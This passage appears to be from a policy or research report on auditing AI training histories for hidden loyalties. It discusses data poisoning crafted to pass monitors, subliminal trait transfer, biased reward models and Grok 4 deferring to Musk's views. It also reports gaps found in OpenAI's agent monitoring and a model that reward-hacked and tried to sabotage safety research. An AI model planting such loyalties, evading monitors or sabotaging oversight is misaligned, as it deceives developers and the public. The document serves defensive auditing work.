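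The readers did about as well as guessing. On a balanced set of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. A purpose-built system, which searched the whole dataset and combined what it found with past results from other models, reached 69.7%. The readers knew which failure to look for, whereas an auditor looking for a hidden loyalty may not know whom the model is loyal to. However, the researchers measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how a model behaves in open conversation.

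Someone who can practise against the screening has a further advantage. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude write training data that would pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production but still make a small research model misaligned. Claude succeeded when it had access to the monitor and enough attempts. The test deliberately favoured the attacker, and Anthropic has other defences. Even so, a pass from the monitor is weak evidence that data is harmless if the insider who wrote it could run the same monitor in private.

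Testing a suspicious file by itself can also mislead. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that some examples have little or no effect alone but produce a hidden behaviour when mixed with clean data. In a harmless demonstration, a model trained only on the suspicious examples never answered in German. Adding clean examples raised the rate of German answers to 72% on certain prompts. In an experiment with harmful behaviour, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7%.

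The language models in these experiments had at most 8 billion weights, and the researchers built the data themselves, so the effect may be weaker or rarer in real training. But an auditor who trains a small test model on one suspicious file and sees nothing unusual can't conclude that the file is safe, so the test should use the whole training mixture.

### Traits passed on by another model

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model trained on text written by another model can pick up a trait that has no visible connection with the text. They called this subliminal learning.

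*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a teacher model that it loved cats, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any response that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes named the cat. Reading the training data would not have revealed this preference, because the data contained only numbers.

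The effect occurred only when the teacher and student shared a base model, meaning that they started from the same weights. One hypothesis is that making some tokens more likely always affects the probabilities of unrelated ones. Imitating the teacher's numbers could then make "cat" more likely too. Models with different weights would not normally have the same links between tokens.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of an adapter. It also depended on context. In one case, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it received the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when it received none. Clarke and colleagues did see a trait pass to a student when they trained all the weights, although in most runs it later faded.

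Using a different base model does not guarantee safety. Draganov and colleagues reported in 2026 that a related method could pass a favourable attitude toward a country between models from different developers. It is still unknown whether a disposition to work covertly for a principal could spread this way. Such a disposition would require much more than a preference for a country or an animal.

### A biased filter or reward model

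A data filter can bias a model without adding anything to the dataset. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 articles favourable to a politician and 1,000 critical ones. A filter that is supposed to remove badly written text keeps 900 of the favourable articles but only 600 of the critical ones. Each article in the declared dataset may be accurate and harmless, so the auditor would have to examine the discarded articles to find the bias.

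The choice of training data can affect a model's safety as well as its opinions. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* reports that fine-tuning on a small, deliberately chosen set of harmless examples made models produce much more harmful content. Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic political bias the least concerning kind of subversion, because standard evaluations can detect it fairly easily. A biased filter is therefore more likely to produce a detectable slant than a sophisticated loyalty.

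A reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, has a more direct influence. If it gives slightly higher scores to answers that favour the company's chief executive, training will make such answers more common. The history can accurately list the reward model, the answers and the scores, and a replay will reproduce every score, including the biased ones.

An auditor could test the filter and the reward model with pairs of texts that differ only in the name of the person or company. The reward model should score both texts in a pair about equally, and the filter should keep or discard both. As with many tests of the finished model, the auditor needs a reasonable guess at who the hidden loyalty is to.

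Ordinary scoring mistakes can also have effects that are hard to predict from a description of the reward. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Owain Evans describes a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks while Anthropic was training it. The model became more broadly misaligned and tried to sabotage safety research when Anthropic used it on a real codebase. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also found that reinforcement learning can produce broad misalignment. Both cases show that a model's behaviour can differ greatly from what its declared training would suggest, though neither involved a hidden loyalty.

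### Grok 4 and instructions given at deployment

A model's behaviour also depends on text it receives after training. Developers usually put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before every conversation. If somebody adds an instruction to favour the company's owner, the weights and the training history stay the same, so even an auditor who understood every training step would miss the change.

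Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, shows how hard it can be to trace loyal-looking behaviour to a cause. As mentioned earlier, it consulted Musk's views before answering some political questions. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". Another user saw it search for its own past statements instead and answer "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok wrote a long comparison of the arguments.

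Willison got Grok to repeat its system prompt, which did not mention Musk and told the model to look for sources representing all sides. He guessed that Grok looked up Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. Four days later, xAI gave much the same explanation. The company added an instruction telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

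If that explanation is right, nobody implanted the behaviour, so it was not a secret loyalty in the sense used here. A complete training history might contain no step that an auditor could identify as the cause, because the behaviour could have come from general knowledge about xAI, an ability to search and a line in the system prompt giving the model's name and maker. But a history would still have let an auditor test the explanation, for example by checking whether training had rewarded answers that matched Musk's views.

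Qureshi describes a subtler case from Evans's research. When users asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, it gave lower estimates if they said they might invest in Anthropic, but not if they mentioned Google or OpenAI. The bias could mislead an investor whether or not anyone intended it.

An audit of behaviour has to cover the system prompt, the model's tools and any other instructions that the serving machines add. The auditor should copy these from the machines, because a model asked to repeat its instructions may leave something out. The developer should also seal each version of them with its dates of use.

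### What an accurate history still makes possible

Suppose users report that a model seems to favour a particular politician. An accurate history gives investigators a list of datasets, teacher models and reward models to examine, and the names of the people who prepared or approved them. Otherwise, they would first have to find out what the developer trained the model on.

The developer can also repeat a suspect stage without a particular dataset and compare the resulting models. Repeating a stage the size of one of the Olmo team's supervised fine-tuning trials would cost roughly $18,000 at the earlier price, and the developer would also have to repeat every later stage. Repeating pretraining would cost about $2 million for Olmo 3 32B and far more for a frontier model.

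In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, removing either the clean data or the suspicious data could eliminate the hidden behaviour. If a behaviour disappears when investigators leave out one dataset, they have shown that the dataset contributed to it, but not that anyone tampered with that dataset. They would also need to examine the remaining data.

Comparing two models is useful only if the auditor has a test that reveals the behaviour, and a narrow loyalty might escape the test in both. But the developer can remove a suspect source without proving it did harm. If the developer learns that an employee was working for a foreign intelligence service, it can find the datasets that person prepared, retrain without them and replace the model. This makes it especially important to record who contributed each dataset.

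Preserved data may also become more informative as methods improve. The gap between ordinary AI readers and the specialised system that Chen and colleagues built suggests that a better reader could find problems that an earlier one missed in the same dataset. Balcells Obeso and colleagues suggest using their deceptive examples to test and improve future monitors. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) investigates whether harmful answers can be traced to the training examples behind them by comparing the weight changes that each answer and example would produce. Such methods need the original examples, so a developer that keeps only hashes of its data cannot use them.

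Even with a complete history, investigators have no reason to repeat a particular training stage unless someone notices something wrong. Auditors could partly compensate by periodically re-examining preserved datasets with newer tools, starting with data that only a few people prepared.

### Recording the lineage of teachers and reward models

The checkpoint lineage described earlier connects models through their weights, so it would not show that one model wrote or filtered another's training data, or scored its answers. The history therefore needs to include these links as well as those for training and merging.

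| Model | Its influence on the model being trained | What the history should record |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Writes training examples | Hash of its weights, its base model, its instructions and the examples it wrote |
| Reward model or judge | Determines which answers training encourages | Hash of its weights, its training history, its instructions and the scores it gave |
| Filter | Determines which documents the developer keeps | Its version, settings and training history, and a copy or sample of what it rejected |

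In the subliminal learning experiment, the teacher model's preference for cats came from a system prompt, not from its weights. An auditor could therefore verify the teacher's entire training history and still miss the source of the trait.

Subliminal learning is most likely when the teacher and student share a base model, so in those cases the auditor should investigate the teacher more closely, even if the text it wrote looks harmless. Clarke and colleagues also warn about training one student on the outputs of several specialised teachers. If one teacher has an unintended trait, the student might show it only in that teacher's subject, where a general evaluation could miss it. With a record of which teacher wrote each example, the auditor would know which subjects to test.

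Those records should stay separate from the training text. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing tags and templates that identify the source before mixing data from different models, because the student model could learn to associate a trait with a particular tag or template. They have not yet tested this precaution.

An auditor who traced every teacher and reward model back to its own teachers could end up auditing most of a company's models, as well as models from other companies. A sensible place to start would be teachers that share the student's base model and reward models used shortly before release. For another company's model, the developer may be able to record only the version name, the dates of use, the instructions and the outputs. The auditor could reread those outputs, but would need the other company's help to find out how it had trained the model.

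## What access the audit needs and who controls it

The checks in the earlier sections all require access to records, code or machines, and at present the developer usually decides whether an auditor gets it. For example, an auditor who has only a list of declared runs can't match jobs to runs, because that also requires the job log.

### Five levels of access

| Access | Checks that become possible | What the developer could still withhold | Closest assurance level |
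|---|---|---|---|
| Written declarations | Looking for contradictions, such as a stage that starts from weights no earlier stage produced | All the underlying records | 1 |
| Documents the developer selects | Comparing those datasets, configurations and logs with the declaration | Any file that doesn't fit the declaration | 2 |
| Read-only search of logs and code | Matching jobs, data reads and checkpoints in both directions; reading the code that ran; compute accounting | Systems left out of the search, and entries deleted before it began | 3 |
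| Replay on the developer's machines | Testing whether a declared step gives its recorded result; measuring utilisation | Branches that nobody recorded | 3 |
| Records outside the developer's control | Comparing the developer's logs with invoices, chip sales, sealed hashes and power readings | Machines and accounts that none of these records covers | 4 |

The last column uses Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels. The match is approximate, because their levels also depend on how long the audit lasts and how independent the auditors are. At level 1, the auditor receives formal statements about training and takes them largely at face value. Level 2 adds samples of training logs, subsets of the training data and records of how the company allocated its compute. At level 3, the auditor may examine any system, process or decision. Level 4 adds hardware attestation, unannounced inspections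 and several independently selected audit teams.

In the five-job example, neither the declaration nor a folder with the logs of jobs 1 to 4 would contain any hint of job 5. Replaying jobs 1 to 4 wouldn't reveal it either, because they happened as described. An auditor who could search the scheduler's log would see job 5 unless somebody had deleted the entry. In that case, the auditor would need a record that the developer couldn't edit, such as an outside storage company's log of who wrote X.

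The most valuable increase in access is probably from reading selected documents to searching the records, because the auditor then chooses what to look at. A selection can be badly incomplete even when nobody intends to mislead. The first set of transcripts that OpenAI gave METR after the Hugging Face attack contained only about 30% of the relevant activity.

An auditor doesn't have to obtain these kinds of access in order. For example, a regulator could collect chip-sales records without entering the developer's building, although such records rarely show what a particular job did. During a replay, a dishonest developer could program its own machine to display a matching hash, so the auditor should calculate the hashes on separate equipment.

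Brundage and colleagues accept that when the stakes are very high, even level 3 would not satisfy a party who expects the company to deceive them at every opportunity. An auditor who suspects the company's leadership of building a loyalty into the model is in that position.

### What METR could see at OpenAI

METR worked inside OpenAI twice in the summer of 2026. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing how the company monitors its own AI agents. They could read OpenAI's internal codebase and documentation, as well as the monitoring model's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. Only OpenAI staff received their full 61-page report.

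*Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) describes two researchers' access to OpenAI's codebase under strict conditions. They worked with an escort on site, using OpenAI devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI removed some details from the account they published. They found several gaps through which agents could have escaped monitoring. Their access was close to what a training audit would need, but they used it to study the monitoring system, not to trace how any model was made.

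The second visit was the six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed on seven questions with the researchers. The researchers could ask for datasets but could not retrieve data from OpenAI's infrastructure themselves or run the research model responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work, and it removed some of the context on how that model had been trained.

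Two of the topics left out would be central to a training audit: how the agents' behaviour arose in training, and whether the research model could have influenced OpenAI's products indirectly, for example by generating training data for other models. METR also admits that while drafting the report it kept in mind that a harsh account might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. It stands by its conclusions and took no payment beyond the computing credit, but an auditor that depends on companies for future invitations still has a reason to be lenient.

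### Embedded evaluators

According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leading AI companies promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators see how they train, test and deploy models, with much the same access as their own staff. Before then, outside assessments depended heavily on what companies chose to share. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, combined public evidence with models and information that the participating companies provided.

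Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work with such access and would publish its results. The team has six people, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

OpenAI followed in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for setting the scope, working in a secure on-site environment, resolving disputes and publishing results. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the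 choice of organisations but also concludes that the access falls short of Altman's promise.

The four projects vary widely in scope. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models after training, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, and one of their four questions is whether training rewards models for subverting oversight. That question is the closest any of the projects comes to a training audit, but it concerns goals that models develop by accident, while an auditor looking for a secret loyalty needs to know what someone did on purpose.

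Every training audit should let the auditor publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, as OpenAI agreed to do in the pilot described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Readers can then tell whether an auditor looked and found nothing or never got to look. Apollo used this freedom in December, when it reported that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that the limits might prevent a definite finding.

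None of these projects covers a model's full training history, and no outside body appears to have audited a frontier model's full history. At best, current practice meets parts of the table's third row, for questions the developer has agreed to.

### Trade secrets, security, cost and delay

Developers have commercial and security reasons to limit access. Anthropic says it can't publish some commercially sensitive information, such as details about compute and training, and a training audit deals almost entirely with those details. Some of the information could also help malicious actors, and each auditor with access to the weights is another person who could steal them.

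Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the largest companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and level 3 and 4 audits several million dollars a year. OpenAI's research compute for 2025 alone was projected to cost about $9 billion. Companies may find it harder to spare the time of knowledgeable staff. METR spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth over three short visits in July and August, while the company was still investigating the same attack.

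An auditor can reduce the delay to a release by matching records while development continues. Replaying one of the Olmo team's supervised fine-tuning trials would take about 36 hours on the same number of chips, which is tolerable before a major release, but replaying months of reinforcement learning would take too long.

The simplest way to protect secrets is to bring the auditor to the evidence, as OpenAI did. Brundage and colleagues add that a company could show the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or have an AI system summarise it for the others. A summary would be a poor basis for matching job records, because the whole finding may be that one line is missing from them.

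In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the law professor Lilian Edwards calls embedding auditors among employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, objects to letting the company redact the results. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable. That distinction is hard to apply here, because the evidence for an undeclared training run would be a proprietary dataset, configuration and log. A workable rule might let the company remove the evidence, but never the conclusion, from the public version, with an unredacted copy going to a regulator.

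A jointly secured computer would let the auditor test material without reading it. Both sides would inspect and guard the machine so that neither could open it alone. The developer would load the checkpoint, code and data, and the machine would replay the training step and report only the verdict. This would also prevent the developer from displaying a false match. The two sides would have to agree in advance on what the machine may report, since a detailed explanation of a failure could reveal the developer's secrets. When Baker and colleagues listed the open problems in July 2025, nobody had built suitable clusters.

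### Proving a training step without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In the earlier example, where a weight moved from 0.80 to 0.75, the auditor might hold only fingerprints of the old weight, the new weight and the batch of data. The developer can then prove that they know values matching all three fingerprints, and that the declared update rule turns the old weight into the new one. The auditor can check the proof without learning any of the values.

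Zero-knowledge proofs are hard to use for training because they take so much computation. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang review the existing systems in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. One system takes just under 15 minutes to prove one forward pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Another can prove one step of adapter training on a model of that size in about 250 seconds, so proving a run of 2,000 steps would take nearly six days. Baker and colleagues put the overhead for training at about 500,000-fold. The existing systems also prove a simplified version of the arithmetic, which rounds numbers differently from a GPU.

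Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to avoid most of that work by proving only samples:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the model's design, the dataset and the initial weights.
2. During training, the chips hash intermediate results from every layer at every step, and network taps hash the traffic between machines.
3. The auditor picks a step after the developer has sealed these hashes.
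4. The developer re-runs that step and feeds the results privately into a proof program.
5. The program checks that the results match the earlier hashes and that randomly chosen parts of the arithmetic are correct.

The taps matter because otherwise the developer would write every hash itself and could invent a consistent set for a run that never happened.

Making the calculations deterministic and hashing would add an estimated 2 to 10% to the cost of a $100 million pretraining run. Most of the increase comes from deterministic calculations, which added 1.6 to 8.2% in tests on a 7-billion-weight model with eight GPUs. The estimate assumes that hashing will add 0.5 to 1.5%, although the version described so far adds 1.6 to 3.3%. It excludes the work of producing the proofs.

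I would treat the lower end of that range with caution. Xia and colleagues measured a 13 to 50% slowdown on a model of the same size, and almost all of it came from determinism. Large runs also often split individual layers between chips, and the existing deterministic settings then reduce communication bandwidth by 64 to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would have to write a replacement for those settings.

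| Method | What the auditor sees | Added cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection on site | The records themselves, on the developer's devices | Mainly staff time | In use since 2026 |
| Jointly secured computer | A verdict on each test | The computation for each replay, plus building and guarding the machine | Not yet built in July 2025 |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Hashes and proofs | An estimated 2 to 10% of training, plus producing the proofs | Prototype estimated for about mid-2029 |

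The last date comes from a June 2026 estimate of 36 months. Thirteen research and engineering problems remain open. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think specially designed verification chips would take six to ten years.

The design's main drawback for secret loyalties is its scope. It covers pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, models that use only some of their weights for each token, or traffic between chips inside one server. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues start with pretraining because every later model descends from it, but a hidden fine-tuning run would normally come after pretraining. As with replay, the sampling could miss a single bad step, and the proofs would not reveal training on machines outside the scheme.

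### What the law can compel

A developer can end voluntary access whenever it wants. Three laws impose duties that a developer can't end at will, but those laws were written mainly to manage dangerous capabilities and accidents.

| Law | What the developer must provide | Does it reach logs and code? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation on request; a public summary of the training content | Code explicitly, logs probably, but only if the AI Office asks |
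| California's SB 53 | A public safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports and summaries of some risk assessments | No, only summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A similar framework and incident reports | No, only summaries |

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include the training methods, the main design choices, where the data came from, and the compute and time used. It is a written declaration, as defined in the first table. Its compute figure can be off by 30% and omits most experiments, as explained earlier.

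The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can demand the documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance, which seems broad enough to include scheduler logs and resolved configurations. If that information is insufficient, or if the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model or have independent experts do so. The Office can then request access to the model, including its source code. A developer that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

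These powers go well beyond anything METR had, but they still depend on the developer to answer truthfully. The articles don't provide for searching a general-purpose model developer's premises, and the AI Office has to know which records to ask for. Because it may not know that a particular job exists, a useful demand would cover every job on a named cluster between two dates.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and send summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use to the state. They may redact trade secrets from published documents but must keep the unredacted versions for five years. The law does not require developers to list their training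 runs. The state could seek internal records in a lawsuit, but it would first need grounds to sue. New York's act takes the same general approach.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

If leadership controls the records, people may be the best remaining source. Chiodo thinks a million documents would help auditors no more than none: "These auditors need access to people, primarily." He also wants the audit team to mirror the development team, because an auditor who has never run a training cluster won't know which answers sound wrong.

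Brundage and colleagues include interviews at every level, from a few key staff at level 1 to all relevant personnel at level 3 and short-notice interviews at level 4. For a training audit, the most useful people to interview are probably those who handle the machines. The auditor could ask a cluster administrator to list every system that stores job records before showing them the developer's list. Finance staff could do the same for cloud accounts. The auditor should choose interviewees without the leadership's help and speak to them separately, because this makes a prepared story harder to keep consistent.

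The chance that somebody speaks up depends on how many people know. If each would report a secret run with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.9^*n*

for *n* people. That gives 10% for one person, 41% for five and 88% for twenty. The 10% is invented, and leaders would pick people they trust, so the real chances could be lower. The formula also helps explain why good records make whistleblowing more effective. A person with enough access could carry out a small fine-tuning run alone in under an hour, but altering the scheduler, storage and network logs afterwards might require help from several teams. If AI agents can do that work, fewer people need to know.

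The law protects some whistleblowers. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, and must not share a report with an executive accused in it. But covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who maintains the storage system and notices unexplained weights may not qualify. A hidden political loyalty in a model may also fall outside the act's definition of catastrophic risk. Other California law protects employees who report illegal conduct more generally. In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive, which also covers contractors, to breaches of the act.

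Brundage and colleagues propose that, at level 4, bounties be paid to people who disclose unaccounted compute or theft. Rewards could attract false accusations, so the auditor would need a way to check each claim. Sealed logs suit this well. If a tip names a cluster and a date, the auditor can ask for that day's entries and compare their hash with the one sealed at the time, treating a missing file as a failed check.
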